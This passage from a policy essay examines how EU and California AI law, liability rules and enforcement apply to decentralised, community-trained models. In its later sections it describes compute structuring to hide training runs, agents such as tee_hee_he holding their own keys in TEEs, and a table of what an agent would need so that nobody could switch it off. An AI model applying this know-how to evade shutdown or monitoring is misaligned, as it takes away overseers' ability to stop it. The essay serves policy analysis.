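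The AI Act places its duties on the "provider". A European Commission question-and-answer page defines this as any person, authority or "other body" that develops a model and places it on the market, even free of charge. Offering the weights for download counts as placing the model on the market, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For a consortium, the provider is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The 70 operators have no coordinator, so the Commission would probably have to treat the whole group as the provider, but it would still have no point of contact. Providers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative whom authorities can contact, and the exemption for open-source models ends when a model poses a systemic risk. This would give the Commission a contact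 only if one of the 70 made the appointment.

The table compares the main duties. The California column assumes a larger model, above 10²⁶ operations.

| Task | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Register the model | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the threshold, even before training ends | No registration, but developers must publish a short report on each model |
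| Test it | Evaluate it and try to make it misbehave, throughout its life | Only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Report incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Withdraw it | The Commission may request this from the provider | No power to order it |
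| Compensate victims | No; the Act provides for fines | No; penalties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue |

If the operators failed to register the model, the Commission could designate it as a systemic risk without their cooperation, but it would have to find them to collect a fine.

Testing is less of a problem once anyone can download the weights. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins when its main training run starts, and only the operators could have assessed its risks before release.

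Incidents are harder to track because the 70 operators cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, whereas a company that serves a closed model can look for misuse in its own records. California also accepts reports from the public, so a victim could report an incident that the developers never heard about. The state's list of incidents includes unauthorised access to the weights that leads to death or injury, which makes little sense for a model that anyone may download.

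*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask only providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The site that hosts the download is not the provider, so the article does not cover it. Even if the site agreed to remove the files, existing copies would keep working.

SB 53 may also fail to cover a group that trains a model together. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, the necessary computing power. If the 70 operators trained a model with 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each would have used 2 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. A court would have to decide whether the group counts as one person, or whether whoever started the run intended to use everyone's processors. Even if the group were covered, it would face no penalty under SB 53 unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. The legislature wanted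 to spare smaller developers, but acknowledged that it might later need further laws for them.

Authorities will find it much easier to reach companies that build products with the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the imagined model, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than most companies would use. But if the original developers explicitly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there becomes the model's provider. A small firm in Lyon could then have to document and test a model it had no part in training, which gives it good reason to choose a model from a developer it knows.

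### Who pays for the harm

Suppose a pharmacy buys a chatbot based on this model, and the chatbot recommends a fatal dose. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that sells a product containing such software can still be liable. The patient's family would therefore most likely sue the company that sold the chatbot. It is unclear whether operators who earn tokens are acting commercially.

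American courts have had to decide whom to hold responsible for a DAO. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, sued Ooki DAO, whose token holders governed a trading platform. According to the agency, the founders had handed the platform to the DAO hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. The agency delivered its lawsuit through the website's chat box and online forum. The judge also wanted it to serve an identifiable token holder if possible, and it served the two founders. In June 2023 the judge ruled that the DAO was a "person" under the law and fined it $643,542. His order to take down the website also applied to the companies hosting it. Ooki DAO never defended itself in court, which makes the case a weak precedent.

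Two other Californian cases concern the members' liability. People in California can become partners without meaning to by running a business together for profit, and each partner can owe the partnership's entire debt. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users who had lost money in a hack argued that the holders of voting tokens were partners, and the judge let the claim proceed. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another judge let a similar claim proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly taken part in governance, but dismissed it against a fourth. Neither ruling finally decided whether these members had to pay.

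If a court treated the 70 operators as partners and awarded $7 million in damages, an equal share would be $100,000. A victim who could identify only one operator could demand the full $7 million from that person, who would then have to find the other 69 to recover their shares. An operator who merely rented out processors and never voted might argue that they were a supplier, not a partner. Making each partner liable for the full amount places the greatest burden on members who use their real names, which gives operators a reason to stay anonymous.

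DAO members can protect themselves by forming a legal entity, as Wyoming has allowed since 2021. This normally limits their losses to what they put in. The entity must also have a registered agent in the state, which gives regulators someone to contact.

### Linked data centres and community runs

Kryś and colleagues say that policymakers often confuse training across one company's linked data centres with community training runs. They also note that no existing training system is fully decentralised.

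When one company links its data centres, authorities still know whom to regulate. But a developer could hide a large training run by renting from many cloud companies at once, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. If a developer split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally among 20 cloud companies, each would see only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little to raise suspicion. The developer would still have the same legal duties, because the thresholds apply to the whole model.

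Cloud companies could look for regular traffic between such clusters. This is harder with the methods used for training over the internet, since the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only every 38 minutes. A developer could also vary the timing of the traffic to disguise it. Kryś and colleagues conclude that cloud companies would have to share information about their customers, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try such a scheme.

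Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents decentralised training as less worrying. It cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power. They argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even if they spread the training over many sites. Cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use, and building secret sites would require laying conspicuous amounts of optical fibre.

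This answers the worry about large companies better than the worry about 70 strangers. Transformer relies on Ege Erdil of Epoch AI for its view of community runs, and he considers the internet too slow and unreliable for training leading models. Covenant-72B does not refute him, because it is far from the frontier. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. They recommend judging decentralised models by how much they add to the danger from other models. If decentralised models are far behind and society has adequate defences, governments may not need to intervene.

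According to Epoch AI's later assessment, enforcement that depends on large data centres cannot reach models small enough for a community to train elsewhere. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could reach twice the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk in 100 days.

Reinforcement learning could widen the gap, because volunteers can do much of the work with little communication. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a group starting from an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP to improve it without becoming a provider. Developers often get large gains in reasoning with much less compute than that.

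### Agents that nobody can switch off

People who value blockchains for resisting censorship want programs to keep running when a government or company tries to stop them. The property that protects a program publishing banned news also protects harmful programs, such as one that steals money. Suppose 20 hosts each run a copy of a program, and the authorities have an independent 90% chance of shutting down each copy. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

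Open weights alone do not put a large model beyond the control of authorities, because the processors for running it at scale are usually in data centres that authorities can find, as Kryś and colleagues point out. A network that spread inference over many small machines could remove this last point of control. Allen and colleagues count "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but say researchers still need to establish which of these threats are realistic.

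Blockchains let anyone create a wallet without identification, so a developer can give an AI agent the key to one. Such an agent may still be easy to stop. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous on X in 2024, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet and could turn the program off.

Other developers have deliberately given up some of this control. In October 2024, Nous Research and researchers at Flashbots ran an agent called tee_hee_he inside a TEE. It changed the password of its own X account and created the key to its own Ethereum wallet, so that its makers could not use either. The arrangement was temporary, and whoever ran the server could still switch the agent off. Spore.fun, which started two months later, also ran agents in TEEs. They issued tokens to raise money for their own hosting, and successful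 ones could create successors.

An agent that nobody could switch off would need much more than a secret key.

| Requirement | Who could still stop the agent |
|---|---|
| A key that exists only inside TEEs | A host who extracts the key by attacking the hardware |
| Software that nobody can change | Anyone who finds an exploitable bug, since nobody can repair it |
| Several hosts, and a way to move the key to a new TEE | All the hosts together, or a chipmaker that stops certifying their processors |
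| A model | The provider, if the model is closed; nobody, if the agent has its own copy |
| Regular income | Customers, and the exchanges that convert its tokens |

The last requirement is hard to meet. At $2 per processor-hour, running a large model on eight processors costs about $140,000 a year, and backup copies with two other hosts would triple this. An agent running a small model on one processor would need about $17,500 a year, and a fraudulent agent might earn that more easily than an honest one.

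In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) describe a DAO run entirely by AI, which could sell its own content and use the money to buy data and computing power. They support decentralised AI but concede that such a DAO would be difficult to shut down. They add that this might not matter, because people might be unable to stop an AI with human-level general abilities even on a company's own servers. That may be true of a very capable system, but for the much weaker agents that people can build now, it matters a great deal whether they run on one known server or on a hundred unknown ones.

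The law may also fail to reach a program that nobody controls. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hide where cryptocurrency came from. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), an appeals court ruled that the contracts nobody could change were not property, so the Treasury could not block them under the law it had used. Legislators could change that law, but the contracts would keep running, so a government can more easily punish people for using such a program than stop it.

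### Whom else the law could reach

If authorities cannot find the developers, they can place duties on businesses the developers need. Financial regulation offers a precedent. Allen and colleagues describe American guidance from 2013 that left ordinary users of virtual currency alone but treated those who exchange or administer it as money transmitters. Each transmitter has duties because of what it does, even if nobody is in charge of the currency.

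The nearest equivalent for AI is a duty on hosts. The law could require cloud companies to identify anyone who rents a large amount of computing power, and download sites to remove models that an authority has banned. These duties would not apply to the 70 operators' own machines. The largest cloud companies, some of which, such as Google, develop AI models themselves, would also learn more about their customers' work and have more reasons to refuse them service.

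Governments can also regulate chip sellers. Kryś and colleagues suggest basing export controls more on memory speed and the connections between processors inside a server, because slow connections between sites are now less of an obstacle. This would make it harder to assemble good training machines anywhere, but a few manufacturers and the governments that license their exports would decide who may buy them.

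Networks that pay in tokens depend on people being able to exchange those tokens for ordinary money. An authority could ban exchanges from trading the token of a network that had trained an unregistered model, or order the token's issuer to stop paying contributors. Neither measure would stop volunteers. Enforcement through payments works best where someone can change the payment rules, as Bittensor's three key holders can, so it gives issuers a reason to keep that power.

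A network could also split its model so that no participant holds all the weights, as Pluralis hopes to do. If it divided the model into ten sections and put each on five machines, the authorities could stop the whole model by switching off the five machines that hold any one section, whereas if all 50 machines held complete copies, they would have to find every one. But ten participants with different sections could combine them into a full copy. Somebody also has to assign the sections, as Pluralis did in its latest run. Such a network could not claim the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, because these require public weights.

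The network could instead elect an emergency council. Arbitrum, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, has a council of 12 people, any nine of whom can change its software immediately in an emergency. An attacker would need nine keys to misuse this power, and four members could block an emergency change by refusing to sign. Requiring fewer signatures would make it easier to stop a dangerous model, but also easier to shut down a legitimate one. Voters need to know who they are electing, so courts, governments and criminals would also know who to put pressure on. The council could stop only machines whose software checked for its signatures, so anyone with a full copy of the weights could remove that check and keep running the model.
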